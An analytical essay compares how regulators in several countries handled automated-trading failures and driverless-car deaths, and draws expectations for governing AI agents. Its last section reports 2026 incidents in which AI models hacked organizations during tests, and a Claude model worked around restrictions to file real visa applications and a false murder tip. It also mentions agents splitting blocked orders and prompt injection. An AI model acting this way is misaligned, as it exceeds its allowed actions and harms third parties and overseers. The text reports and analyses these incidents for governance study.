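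Min and Borch found that automated markets are complex and tightly coupled, and they ask what trading firms can do about it. They look to high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers, which run dangerous operations with very few accidents. Their staff treat small anomalies as warnings, and even junior staff can stop an operation that looks unsafe. Min and Borch think trading firms should adopt such habits, but they point out that what keeps one firm safe can make the market less stable.

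Suppose 20 market makers each set their software to stop quoting when a price moves 2 percent within a minute. This is a sensible kill switch for each firm, since the move may come from a faulty data feed. But a real 2 percent fall will make all 20 stop together, and the price will fall much further. The Australian central bank suspected something similar in the yen market. Reviewing firms one at a time would not reveal the problem, because every firm would pass.

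### Forced sales in crypto

The same paradox appeared on a larger scale in the crypto market. On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices plunged. Exchanges forcibly closed a record of more than $19 billion in positions within about a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

Many crypto traders bet with borrowed money. Someone who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the full $1,000 if the price falls 10 percent, so the exchange automatically sells the bitcoin a little before that point. As with stop-loss orders, one forced sale can trigger the next. US stock exchanges all halt trading if the market falls far enough, but crypto exchanges had no common circuit breaker.

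When forced sales could not cover the losses, some exchanges also closed the positions of traders who were winning. This kept the exchanges solvent. But some of those traders had bet against bitcoin to offset losses on bitcoin they owned, and they lost that protection during the crash.

A token called USDe, which is meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued traders' collateral at its own market's prices, so customers who had pledged the token faced forced sales because too few people were buying it on that one exchange. The company paid about $283 million in compensation and changed how it valued such tokens. These repairs were serious, but they covered only one exchange, and the market still had no common trading halt across exchanges. Regulators had limited means to impose one because much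 of this trading took place offshore.

The automatic controls in crypto protected the exchanges by adding to the selling, so the later calm did not show that the crash had been contained. Officials had never set a common standard for halting the crypto market, so the calm also did not mean that they had lowered their standards, as they had with the yen.

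## Did other countries respond differently?

In 2013 Germany began to license high-frequency traders, which the CFTC and the SEC both later tried and failed to do. India and China had trading disasters in 2012 and 2013, and their officials handled them quite differently than American officials did. None of these countries banned automated trading, but they differed from the United States in who may trade, who bears the cost of a mistake, and how much freedom officials have to punish.

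### Germany licenses the traders

Germany passed a law on high-frequency trading (HFT) without first having a failure on the scale of the flash crash. *German High Frequency Trading Act* (2012) dates the finance ministry's first draft of the law to 30 July 2012, two days before Knight Capital's failure. Parliament adopted the law on 28 February 2013. BaFin, the country's financial regulator, said the law aimed to curb the "potential risks" of HFT.

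Until then, a firm that traded only with its own money needed no licence from BaFin. The CFTC was concerned about the same gap when it proposed Regulation AT. The German law closed it for HFT firms, including non-members with direct electronic access to a German exchange, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Germany adopts new prudential rules for high frequency trading* explains. According to slides by BaFin's Birgit Ortkemper, *Overview on HFT Act* (2013), the law's rules on how firms organize and control their trading covered all algorithmic trading, including slower execution algorithms.

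BaFin's *Translation of the main provisions of the High Frequency Trading Act* (2014) also lists new provisions on fees, order-to-trade ratios and minimum tick sizes. A firm that enters 1,000 orders and completes 10 trades has an order-to-trade ratio of 100 to 1. Limiting this ratio discourages firms from entering large numbers of orders they will cancel. The tick size is the smallest amount by which a price can change. If it is one cent, a fast trader can't jump ahead of a bid of €10.00 by bidding €10.001.

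These provisions restrict a style of trading more than they prevent accidents. Most of Knight's unwanted orders were dangerous because they resulted in trades, so its order-to-trade ratio would probably have looked normal. The organizational rules were more relevant to a failure like Knight's.

The German law largely anticipated MiFID II, a set of EU rules that governments were still negotiating, according to Mondaq. MiFID II has applied since January 2018. Firms must test their algorithms before using them, be able to cancel all their open orders at once, and assess their own systems every year. HFT firms need authorization even if they trade only for themselves. These requirements are close to what the CFTC wanted from Regulation AT, but they didn't lead to a similar fight over source code.

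The European Parliament had also wanted orders to stay open for at least 500 milliseconds, but the final law left this out. Under such a rule, if a market maker were offering shares at €10.00 when good news made them worth €10.05, other traders would have half a second to buy at the old price. Market makers would protect themselves by offering fewer shares or charging more. The rule might have softened mini crashes that last a second or so, but, like the 50 milliseconds proposed in the United States, it would have done little on 6 May 2010.

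Europe still had accidents under its stricter rules. Citigroup's London arm was subject to the British version of MiFID II when it mistakenly sold $1.4 billion of shares in 2022, and British regulators fined it for weak controls. Europe's experience shows that a large market can license automated traders and keep working, but not that licensing would have prevented the failures in the United States.

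### France and Italy try taxes

France began taxing purchases of large French companies' shares in August 2012, and Italy introduced a similar tax in 2013. Both countries added a separate charge on traders who cancelled or changed too many orders very quickly. That charge was a tax aimed at automated trading, which is one of the signs of backlash. The US Congress had passed nothing like it.

The French charge on cancelled orders had limited reach because it applied only to firms operating in France, while much of Europe's fast trading was based in London. It also exempted market making, which is what many HFT firms do. The broader tax had clearer effects. The economists Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann found that it reduced trading and moved shares from short-term to long-term investors, as its supporters had hoped, but found no sign that this shift improved the market. With less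 trading, shares became harder to buy and sell without moving the price.

That result counts against the idea that a tax would calm markets by driving out fast traders. It is weaker evidence about rare crashes, because a study of ordinary trading can't show whether the same tax would help or hurt on a day like 6 May 2010.

### A wrong box in Mumbai

On 5 October 2012, the Nifty, the main index of India's National Stock Exchange (NSE), fell 15.5 percent within seconds. A client had asked the broker Emkay to sell a basket of the index's shares, and an Emkay dealer meant to sell 1.7 million rupees' worth first. He instead entered 1.7 million as the number of index units, the same mistake Citigroup's trader made almost ten years later. Each unit was worth nearly 5,800 rupees, so the order came to 9.8 billion rupees.

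According to the Securities Appellate Tribunal's *Appeal No. 64 of 2013* (2014), the dealer's computer had crashed that morning, and the replacement had a fresh copy of the order software. The exchange said Emkay had not set risk limits on the new machine or at any other level of its system. The tribunal found that the dealer had ignored several checks on the screen. He noticed his mistake four seconds after sending the order, too late to cancel it.

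The exchange's circuit breaker, which was supposed to stop trading after a 10 percent fall, was also slow. It blocked new orders at once, but the system took six seconds to shut down and kept matching existing orders in the meantime. Emkay lost about 510 million rupees, roughly $10 million, and argued that a prompt halt would have cut the loss to about 190 million. Trading resumed 14 minutes after the halt, and prices recovered.

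NSE (2012) called the orders "non-algo". A person made the error, but software turned that one wrong entry into 59 orders and sent them faster than anyone could react. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) had issued rules for algorithms in March 2012, six months before the crash. The rules required price checks and monitoring of order-to-trade ratios, but because they covered only algorithms, they were little help when a person typed the wrong number.

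SEBI fixed this within ten weeks. Its *Pre-trade Risk Controls* (2012) applied to orders from both people and software. It required exchanges to reject any single order above 100 million rupees and to narrow the range of accepted prices for the main index shares to 10 percent either side of the previous close. It also required a broker's open orders to be cancelled automatically once the broker had used 90 percent of its collateral. Emkay's 59 orders averaged 166 million rupees, so the size limit alone would have stopped many of them. SEBI later told the exchanges to recalculate the index after every trade and to delete unmatched orders when the circuit breaker triggered, which addressed the six-second delay.

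These rules match the failure unusually well. India's Ministry of Finance told parliament in *Trade Halts* (2013) that they were meant to prevent such incidents from recurring. The case that a disaster led to the rules is therefore stronger than it is for most of the American rules, several of which regulators had drafted beforehand.

### Who should pay for an obvious mistake?

The exchange fined Emkay 2.5 million rupees and stopped it from trading for three days, but refused to cancel the trades. Emkay appealed, arguing that nobody could have mistaken such a huge order for a real one. The tribunal's majority replied that letting brokers cancel orders for being absurdly large would reward carelessness, because a broker that typed 10 billion instead of 100 million would be better off for having made the bigger mistake.

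The tribunal was more troubled by two of the buyers. These brokers had placed orders about 18 percent below the market price, apparently as a regular practice, in case somebody made an error like Emkay's. One had entered buy orders worth 271 times its available collateral, and the other 144 times. They made tens of millions of rupees, and the exchange fined them 2 to 2.5 million each. The tribunal said such small fines would embolden them, and told the exchange to reconsider the penalties and their trades with Emkay.

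Low bids pose a difficulty for any policy on mistaken trades. They help to stop a crash, and the buyers who place them take a risk. But a buyer who could not pay for the shares if the price kept falling adds a second danger. The Leap Journal was less critical of the buyers, noting that the exchange's circulars set no price range for their orders.

### Everbright and the untested button

China's best-known trading failure came ten months after India's. On 16 August 2013, mistaken share purchases by Everbright Securities, a state-controlled broker, pushed the Shanghai Composite Index up 5.96 percent in about two minutes.

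Ouyang Liangyi of Peking University describes the fault in *光大乌龙指*. Everbright's traders were using software to profit from small gaps between the price of an ETF and the prices of the 180 stocks behind it. A trader wanted to resend some orders and asked a programmer how the "redo" button worked. The programmer pressed it to demonstrate. The button should have bought the 24 stocks missing from a basket of the 180, but it called the wrong function and ordered 24 whole baskets.

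The trader had a limit of 80 million yuan, and the orders came to 23.4 billion, almost 300 times as much. The check that should have enforced the limit also failed. The system sent 26,082 orders in two seconds, and 7.27 billion yuan worth had traded before staff cancelled the rest. Everbright had never tested the button, and its risk department could not see what was happening because the trading desk was outside the firm's risk system.

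The failure closely resembled Knight's. In both cases, a function was untested and the controls did not cover the part that failed. MarketPulse reported that the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) blamed design defects rather than human error. Ouyang mostly blames the executives who let the desk operate outside the risk system. His argument is better, since software faults are normal and somebody chose to leave this desk unsupervised.

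### Punished for what happened next

The Shanghai exchange had identified Everbright's account by 11:06 a.m., about a minute after the orders. But the public got no official explanation until the company announced the error at 2:19 p.m. In the meantime, rumours of good news spread and other investors bought. A news outlet reported the mistake, but Everbright's board secretary, who knew nothing about it, denied the story.

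Before the announcement, Everbright protected itself by selling 1.85 billion yuan of shares in the form of ETFs. It also sold 7,130 stock index futures contracts, a position that would gain if the market fell. The index closed down 0.64 percent, and Ouyang calculates that small investors who had bought near the top lost more than 4 percent.

The CSRC treated these sales as insider trading, because Everbright knew why prices had risen and the buyers did not. It also cited misleading information and weak internal controls. The regulator confiscated 87.21 million yuan of gains, according to Shine, and imposed an additional fine of 436 million yuan, five times the confiscated amount, according to China Daily (2013). The total was about $86 million, seven times Knight's penalty. The CSRC also banned four managers from the securities industry for life and ordered the firm to stop trading for its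 own account. One of the four, Yang Jianbo, challenged his punishment in court and lost, Asian Legal Business reported.

Knight bore the cost of its own mistake, whereas Everbright passed much of the cost to people who did not know about the error, which helps explain the harsher penalty. But the ruling leaves the next firm in a difficult position, because waiting to hedge can be expensive. Each further 1 percent fall in the shares Everbright had bought would have cost it about 73 million yuan. Emkay began hedging within about ten minutes of its error and was punished only for the order itself. A clear rule requiring firms to announce a large error before hedging would protect other investors, but only if exchanges can publish the announcement within minutes.

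Shanghai's exchange explained in its undated *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* that every order had obeyed its rules on price and size, and that it had no standard procedure for telling the public about abnormal trading during the day. It let the trades stand, partly because Chinese law protected trades made under the rules and partly because cancelling them would have hurt investors who had sold at high prices. It also cited Emkay's case as a precedent and noted that most examples of cancelled trades came from the United States.

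### Lingjun, where nothing malfunctioned

China's next prominent case involved software that seems to have worked as intended. On 19 February 2024, the investment firm Lingjun sold 1.372 billion yuan of shares on the Shenzhen exchange in 42 seconds. The exchange said its index fell rapidly during that time (Mondo Visione, *Shenzhen Stock Exchange Restricts Ningbo Lingjun’s Trading*, 2024). The Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges barred Lingjun from trading for three days and began proceedings to publicly censure it.

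Lingjun managed more than 60 billion yuan, so the Shenzhen sales were little more than 2 percent of its assets. The sales broke a rule against program trading that endangers the exchange's systems or normal trading order. The firm said it was "deeply sorry" and promised to improve its models, the South China Morning Post reported. Reuters reporters Xue and Zhen described the ban as part of wider official efforts to revive confidence in a falling market. The CSRC denied that the exchanges were restricting selling and said they were acting against abnormal trading, China Daily reported.

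It is hard to tell which account is right, because "normal trading order" has no obvious numerical limit. Under US price bands, traders know in advance which prices the exchange will refuse. A Chinese firm had to guess how much it could sell in a minute before officials objected, and in a weak market the safest choice was to sell less. Regulators can use the standard against harmful trading that nobody foresaw, but they can also use it to punish selling they merely dislike.

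Three months later the CSRC issued rules that Global Times' *China's top securities regulator issues 'comprehensive, systematic regulation' on quantitative trading* (2024) describes as comprehensive. Investors must report their accounts, funds, trading and software before they start program trading, and exchanges must monitor them in real time. The rules came almost eleven years after Everbright's error, so that error is unlikely to be the main reason for them. The timing fits the anger at quantitative funds in early 2024 much better. The rules restrict program trading but still allow it once an investor has reported.

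### India opens the door to small investors

India has made it easier for ordinary people to use trading algorithms. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) cites growing demand as the reason and mentions no accident. Brokers need the exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer and for any change to it. Every order carries a tag that identifies the algorithm, so the exchange can use a kill switch on one faulty algorithm without stopping the broker's other customers from trading.

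The rules distinguish white-box algorithms, whose logic users can see and copy, from black-box ones, whose logic is hidden. Anyone who provides a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed report on how the algorithm works, and register the algorithm again if its logic changes. Investors who write their own programs need to register them only above a certain order rate, which the broker Tradejini gives as 10 orders a second.

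Approving individual algorithms goes further than anything the CFTC proposed, but it may not prevent accidents. An exchange could have approved Knight's new code and still missed the faulty installation. The tags and the kill switch would have been more useful in that case.

The rules were also delayed. SEBI (2025) moved the start for all brokers from August 2025 to April 2026 after brokers and software vendors asked for more time. By November 2026 the NSE was warning brokers not to label ordinary customers as "tech-savvy", a category meant for people who write their own algorithms. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reports that brokers face a penalty of 5,000 rupees for each "tech-savvy" client without a signed statement of eligibility, up to a maximum of 100,000 rupees. A broker reaches that maximum at 20 clients, so the fine is little threat to a large broker.

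### How much depended on American institutions?

| | What authorities punished | What they restricted | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Knight's weak controls, Sarao's spoofing | Unchecked orders, extreme prices | Some rules drafted before the flash crash, others created by it |
| Germany | No comparable domestic case | Unlicensed HFT, excessive orders, tiny price steps | Drafted before Knight's failure, without a major German one |
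| India | Emkay's order, two buyers' lack of collateral | Very large orders, extreme prices, unapproved algorithms | Algorithm rules before the 2012 crash, order limits after it |
| China | Everbright's hedging, Lingjun's rapid selling | Program trading without prior reporting | Everbright punished within months, full rules in 2024 |

Countries with very different governments adopted limits on orders and prices, which suggests that the limits did not depend on American politics. But these countries did not act independently. SEBI studied other countries' practices before it wrote its 2012 rules, and Shanghai's exchange compared its decisions with those made in New York, Tokyo and Mumbai. One influential American example could explain part of the similarity.

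Institutions seem to have mattered most in licensing. Germany avoided the legal problem that defeated the SEC's dealer rule because its parliament changed the banking and securities laws itself. Congress could have done the same by passing Representative Markey's bill. Particular American proposals failed because of the courts and changes in the regulators' leadership, and nobody could rescue them because there was no majority for them in Congress.

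## How far does the trading record carry over to AI?

When automated trading failed in share and futures markets, officials usually had several advantages, whatever their country's politics. The harm was financial and visible within minutes, and exchanges could cancel trades. Most of the firms involved were licensed. Their orders had to pass through a few exchanges, which kept time-stamped records, and a regulator already had powers over the market. How many of these advantages apply to an AI failure depends on what the system is doing.

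An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Some agents trade, while others work inside companies, for example writing software or answering customers. Agents often run on a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many kinds of task.

| What helped in trading | AI agents in trading | AI agents inside companies | General-purpose models |
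|---|---|---|---|
| Harm appears as money within minutes | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Exchanges can cancel trades | Yes | Some actions are reversible | Hardly ever |
| Firms hold licences | Brokers do, their customers often don't | Only in regulated industries | Usually not |
| Orders pass through a few exchanges | Yes, though less so in crypto and currencies | No | Partly, if the developer runs the model |
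| Time-stamped records exist | Yes, for orders | Depends on the company | Depends on the developer |
| A regulator already has powers | Yes | In some industries | Recent or limited |

### Seeing and undoing the harm

A trading agent that made Knight Capital's mistake would lose money just as visibly, but damage from agents doing other work inside a company can take longer to appear. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, warns that a single malicious instruction planted in an agent's input could lead it to delete data, send mass messages or misuse login details. Staff will soon notice missing files, but a stolen password may do no harm for months. A general-purpose model that gives slightly wrong medical advice to a million people could do more damage than either, and the harm would not show up in an account balance as a trading loss does.

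Exchanges could cancel trades because a trade is an entry in a record, and money can put both sides roughly back where they were. Agents' actions are more varied. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep memories over time and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back a mistake. Those 27 range from correcting a false memory to recovering a payment already sent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes standard procedures for undoing agents' actions, but notes that nothing can undo an injury caused by a robot. It also warns that easy reversal could make developers and users less careful. Senator Jim Bunning objected on much the same grounds when exchanges cancelled the worst trades of the flash crash.

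Markets also recover more easily because bargain hunters buy when prices fall absurdly low. Outsiders have no similar incentive to restore a company's deleted files, so most AI failures will not reverse themselves as flash crashes do.

### Who can stop the system?

An exchange can reject an oversized order whether it comes from a person, a simple program or an advanced AI. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that US and EU rules already require such controls for conventional trading software. Outside limits matter more because some AI agents are slow. TradingAgents, one of the systems tested in the paper, took more than four minutes to make a decision, long enough for Knight's router to make about 360,000 trades at its average rate.

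The law on responsibility fits trading agents less well. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) explains that market rules assume an identifiable person made each decision and that firms test a strategy before using it. An agent that learns from the market can change its strategy after the test. The user may also be an ordinary investor without a licence. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a study of compliance controls for trading agents, cites a help page from the broker Robinhood called "Trading with your agent". The broker still has to check the orders, so regulators have someone to hold responsible, but the broker did not build the agent and may know little about it.

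AI agents used by companies have no equivalent of an exchange. They act through email, databases and web browsers, and each company decides what its agents may do. The developer of a general-purpose model can serve as a partial checkpoint. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can block a dangerous request or switch the model off for everyone. It loses that control over any model that people can download and run themselves.

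Record-keeping has the same gap. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act provides for detailed records of certain high-risk systems. Many company agents fall outside that category. An order record also shows only what an agent did. To find out why, investigators would need to know what the agent had read and which tools it had used. In the Knight case, investigators could find the misplaced counter by reading the code, but nobody can yet read an AI model's reasons from its internal numbers in that way.

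Regulators already have more power over trading agents than over other AI systems. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) finds that several European laws give regulators partial grounds to act, but lawmakers designed none of them for financial agents. The trading record is therefore a good guide to AI agents that trade, a weaker guide to agents inside companies, and the weakest guide to general-purpose models.

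### Lessons from the flash crash

Most people who apply the trading record to AI use the flash crash. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), a book on the dangers of machines more capable than people, draws three lessons from it. Simple programs can produce unexpected results when they interact. A program can cause disaster if it keeps acting on a sensible assumption, such as that heavy trading means plenty of willing buyers, after the assumption stops being true. Because machines can fail faster than people can react, safeguards need to be in place beforehand and work automatically.

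The lesson about assumptions has the best support, since it describes the fund company's algorithm well. The lesson about safeguards relies on the five-second pause in E-mini trading, whose effect is uncertain. Knight's failure supports that lesson better, because its staff had 45 minutes to respond and still made things worse. Bostrom called the crash a digression, since the programs were not very intelligent and the threat they posed was "fundamentally different" from that of superintelligence.

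Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the crash as an example of a feedback loop between agents. They expect more such loops as competition pushes firms to use agents that act faster than their human overseers. Their suggestions include forcing agents to pause or return to an earlier strategy when their behaviour passes a set threshold, and limiting how many agents can interact.

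A circuit breaker is safe only if the work it interrupts can wait. Investors can wait five minutes to sell a share, but a hospital may not be able to manage without the agent that schedules its operating theatres. Even in finance, a halt in sterling futures in 2016 led some firms to stop quoting prices elsewhere. Anyone adding a circuit breaker to AI agents first has to decide who will do the agents' work while they are off.

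*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers AI agents that trade and negotiate with each other on a large scale, and warns that a crash among them could spread to the rest of the economy. It proposes that automated overseers watch the market, other systems place temporary holds on suspicious accounts, and people judge only the hardest cases. Tamper-proof records would show what each agent had done. Most of this has a counterpart on a stock exchange, where software enforces price bands and officials rule on disputed trades. But exchanges already controlled access to the market when regulators added those safeguards. An agent economy that grew up without such control would need to create it first, and each participant could gain by trading outside it.

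### When should regulators act?

Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators should sometimes act before the evidence is complete, because harm in a connected system can multiply while they wait. Suppose a fault in a popular AI system affects 100 companies and the number doubles every week. A regulator that waits five weeks for a full report will face 3,200 affected companies. The harm done by restricting the system early typically grows more steadily.

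The argument depends on the harm multiplying. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, but its losses stopped growing soon after the router stopped and Knight had sold its unwanted shares. The harm from a fault in one company's agent may be similarly limited. A fault in a general-purpose model is more worrying because thousands of products may share it.

The trading record also shows a way to act early without committing to a bad rule. The single-stock pauses began as a six-month pilot, so US exchanges could start quickly and improve the rule later. Kolt and colleagues similarly recommend that rules for AI adapt to new information. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) finds that rules for algorithmic trading changed faster after major disruptions, so it would help to have proposals for AI rules ready before a failure, as the SEC did with the market access rule.

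*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) is more concerned with the years before a crash. The market fell in minutes, but the move to automated trading had taken years, and Chin sees this as a precedent for people gradually losing control to AI. Chin acknowledges that nobody died or lost their autonomy. The comparison still has some merit, because two weeks after the crash the heads of the SEC and the CFTC both told senators that turning back was impossible. The people in charge may no longer be able to do without a technology by the time a failure shows that it is dangerous.

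### Would more models make markets safer?

Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, expected the United States to end up with two or three basic AI models, as Morris and Daniel reported in *SEC Chair Gary Gensler predicts A.I. 'will be the center of future crises'* (2023). He feared that if most investors relied on them, many would buy or sell at the same time. Frazier (2024) takes up this warning in *Selling Spirals* and suggests that financial institutions disclose which models they use. Such a list would be far cheaper than the Consolidated Audit Trail and more like large-trader reporting, which has lasted without much trouble.

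The economist Tyler Cowen had already replied to Gensler in a column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2023). Cowen expected the number of models to rise. He argued that a trading firm has good reason to avoid the model everyone else uses, because a rival who can predict that model can profit from its mistakes. He thought regulation would raise costs and favour large firms, and so reduce the variety of models. He preferred to make firms hold more capital so that they could survive losses.

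Variety helps only if it leads firms to behave differently under pressure. In August 2007, one or more large funds that used mathematical models had to sell shares quickly. Their sales lowered the value of similar holdings at other funds, which lost money despite having no formal connection to the sellers. The funds had built their strategies separately, as Cowen would want, but ended up owning much the same shares. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) treats this episode as the closest precedent for AI agents crowding into the same trades.

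A shared safety rule can have the same effect. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* simulated a market in which AI agents sold a share once they had lost 3 percent on it. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limit, and 400 of 450 initial shocks ended with the price falling by more than half. The study recommends that an agent that hits its limit should stop trading and keep its position. This is only a simulation, but forced selling worked in a similar way in crypto markets in October 2025.

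Cowen's argument is also weaker outside finance. Traders profit by being different from one another, but a company that wants an agent to answer its customers will choose one that works well and costs little. If every company chooses the same agent, they will all be exposed to the same faults.

Both Frazier and Cowen choose versions of the flash crash that suit their arguments. Frazier says it happened on an "otherwise normal trading day" and that human intervention repaired it, but the Greek crisis had already shaken the market, and trading software was also involved in the recovery. Cowen says Navinder Sarao's spoofing probably started the crash, but Aldrich and colleagues judged that highly unlikely. Cowen also calls such crashes self-limiting. Most have been so far, because bargain hunters buy when prices fall, but few AI failures will give outsiders a similar incentive to step in and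 reverse them.

### What happened when driverless cars hurt people

Nobody is known to have died in these trading failures, so driverless cars are a useful comparison. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone.

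Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later. Uber resumed tests in Pittsburgh that December, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its driverless-car business to Aurora, another developer. The programme was also very expensive, so the death was probably only one reason for the sale.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, declined faster. On 2 October 2023, another driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had not shown officials the video of the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise later reported that staff had tried to play officials the whole video over a poor internet connection, but had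 not told them what it showed.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators, and a month later General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis. Knight, by contrast, paid a $12 million penalty and kept its licence. The trading case closest to Cruise is Everbright, which sold shares and futures before telling the public about its error and then lost the right to trade for its own account.

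California responded severely to Cruise but continued to allow driverless cars. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its permits and expanded. The state could act quickly because Cruise needed a permit to operate. If a chatbot contributes to someone's death, there is usually no permit to suspend, so the victim's family may have to go to court.

Two cases are too few to separate the punishment for the injury from the punishment for the incomplete disclosure. A death can clearly be enough for a company to lose its permission to test, since Uber lost its permission without a comparable dispute over evidence. Cruise might have survived a suspension over the injury alone, but the incomplete disclosure probably made that impossible.

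### Three objections to the comparison

There are few trading cases, and writers choose among them selectively. The well-documented failures are often the ones that officials took seriously, so they probably make institutions' responses look stronger than they usually are. Writers on AI rely mainly on the flash crash, whose cause is still disputed. Knight's failure is better understood and closer to what could go wrong with an AI agent inside a company if the agent has too much freedom to act and nobody has decided when to switch it off.

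The trading programs were also much simpler than AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues make this point about HFT software, and Bostrom made it about the programs in the flash crash. Knight's router could not look for a way around a limit, but an agent told to sell $10 million of shares might split a blocked order into small pieces or try another account. Controls for AI therefore have to cover everything an agent can do, instead of each action separately. This difference matters less for the human errors. Running untested code, as Knight did, or clicking past warnings, as Citigroup's trader did, would have been just as dangerous with more intelligent software.

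The last objection is that professionals bore most of the trading losses. Knight and Citigroup mostly paid for their own mistakes, though small investors who bought shares after Everbright's error also lost money. AI failures may hurt patients, customers or children, who never chose to take the risk. These victims could attract more public sympathy than a broker did, and so produce a stronger backlash. But if each person loses only a little, they will have the same trouble organizing as the scattered investors Coffee describes.

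### Five expectations for AI

The trading record and the car crashes suggest the following expectations about how institutions will respond to AI failures.

| Expectation | Evidence for it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A failure that costs only money will not stop people using the technology | Automated trading kept growing after the flash crash and Knight | A government bans a whole type of AI agent after such a failure, or its use falls and stays lower for a year |
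| A company that seriously injures someone and misleads officials will lose its permit, if it needs one, while its rivals carry on | Cruise and Waymo | The company keeps its permit, or officials stop the whole industry for more than a year |
| Cheap limits on what AI systems can do will outlast duties to hand over code or large amounts of data | Price bands survived, Regulation AT failed, and the audit trail shrank | After five years, the duties are in force and the limits are gone |
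| Firms will fix the fault that caused a failure but leave others that a general limit would have caught | Knight in 2011 and Citigroup in 2021 | Most firms add general limits after a first failure and rarely have a second |
| Officials will pay less attention to each similar failure if the harm stays small | Treasuries in 2014, sterling in 2016 and the yen in 2019 | Officials investigate the third or fourth such failure as thoroughly as the first |

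The expectation about money is the safest because it held in every country examined here, although France and Italy taxed some fast trading. The expectation about permits is based mainly on a single company, and it has little bearing on general-purpose models, which mostly don't need a permit.

Narrow repairs and fading attention will be hard to measure for AI agents used inside companies, because no exchange records their failures. A lack of reports could mean that the agents are working well or that companies are keeping quiet. The expectation about lasting rules will take longest to test, because a rule adopted in 2026 will not be five years old until 2031.

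## How have AI failures been interpreted and governed so far?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI models had hacked into other organizations during tests. More admissions followed in the autumn. These cases allow an early test of the expectations drawn from the trading record. The evidence so far goes against one of them, that officials would pay less attention to each new failure while the harm stayed small. The US government demanded more of AI companies in October than it had in July.

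### Twenty visa applications and a false murder tip

Anthropic found its July incidents by searching more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported. At first it mainly blamed how people had set up the tests. A misconfiguration had left a path to the internet open, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic argued that the models had reasonably taken the real systems they found for part of a simulation. In a September follow-up, Anthropic still thought proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but wrote that its model, Claude, "should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

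On 9 October the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described Claude misusing real websites. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that one model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them.

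A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the false tip. Its task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the message was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police.

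The police blamed the company and called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic attributed most of the cases in its report to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. That fits the visa applications well but the false tip less well, because nothing was blocking the model when it sent the tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that the instructions banned purchases and logging in but "did not rule out form submissions". Still, a person with the same instructions would have known not to invent a witness to a murder, so the gap in the instructions only partly explains the false tip.

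Anthropic responded by changing its training and cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Knight Capital lacked a general limit of this kind. Anthropic imposed its limit only after a narrower review in July, which had looked for models that reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. That search would miss a model that was using the web as part of its task. The review resembles Knight's narrow repair of 2011, but the comparison is fair only for the 19 applications in August, because the false tip and the first application came before the July disclosure.

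Anthropic took about ten weeks to discover the tip and then up to two weeks to tell the police, who heard about it 81 days after the model sent it. Other companies were slow to report incidents even after they knew about them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that when an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Chinese regulators punished Everbright for a delay of only three hours, but the firm had also used that time to trade.

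In both of Anthropic's best-known cases, the harm stayed small because of luck or someone else's safeguards. A spam filter stopped the tip, and the State Department did not process incomplete forms. A more convincing tip or a complete application might have gotten through.

### A theft and a week of outages

Two other events that autumn raised the question of whether a failure counted as an AI failure. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the crypto exchange Binance, almost 14 times what Knight lost. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's own investigation, the attackers prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

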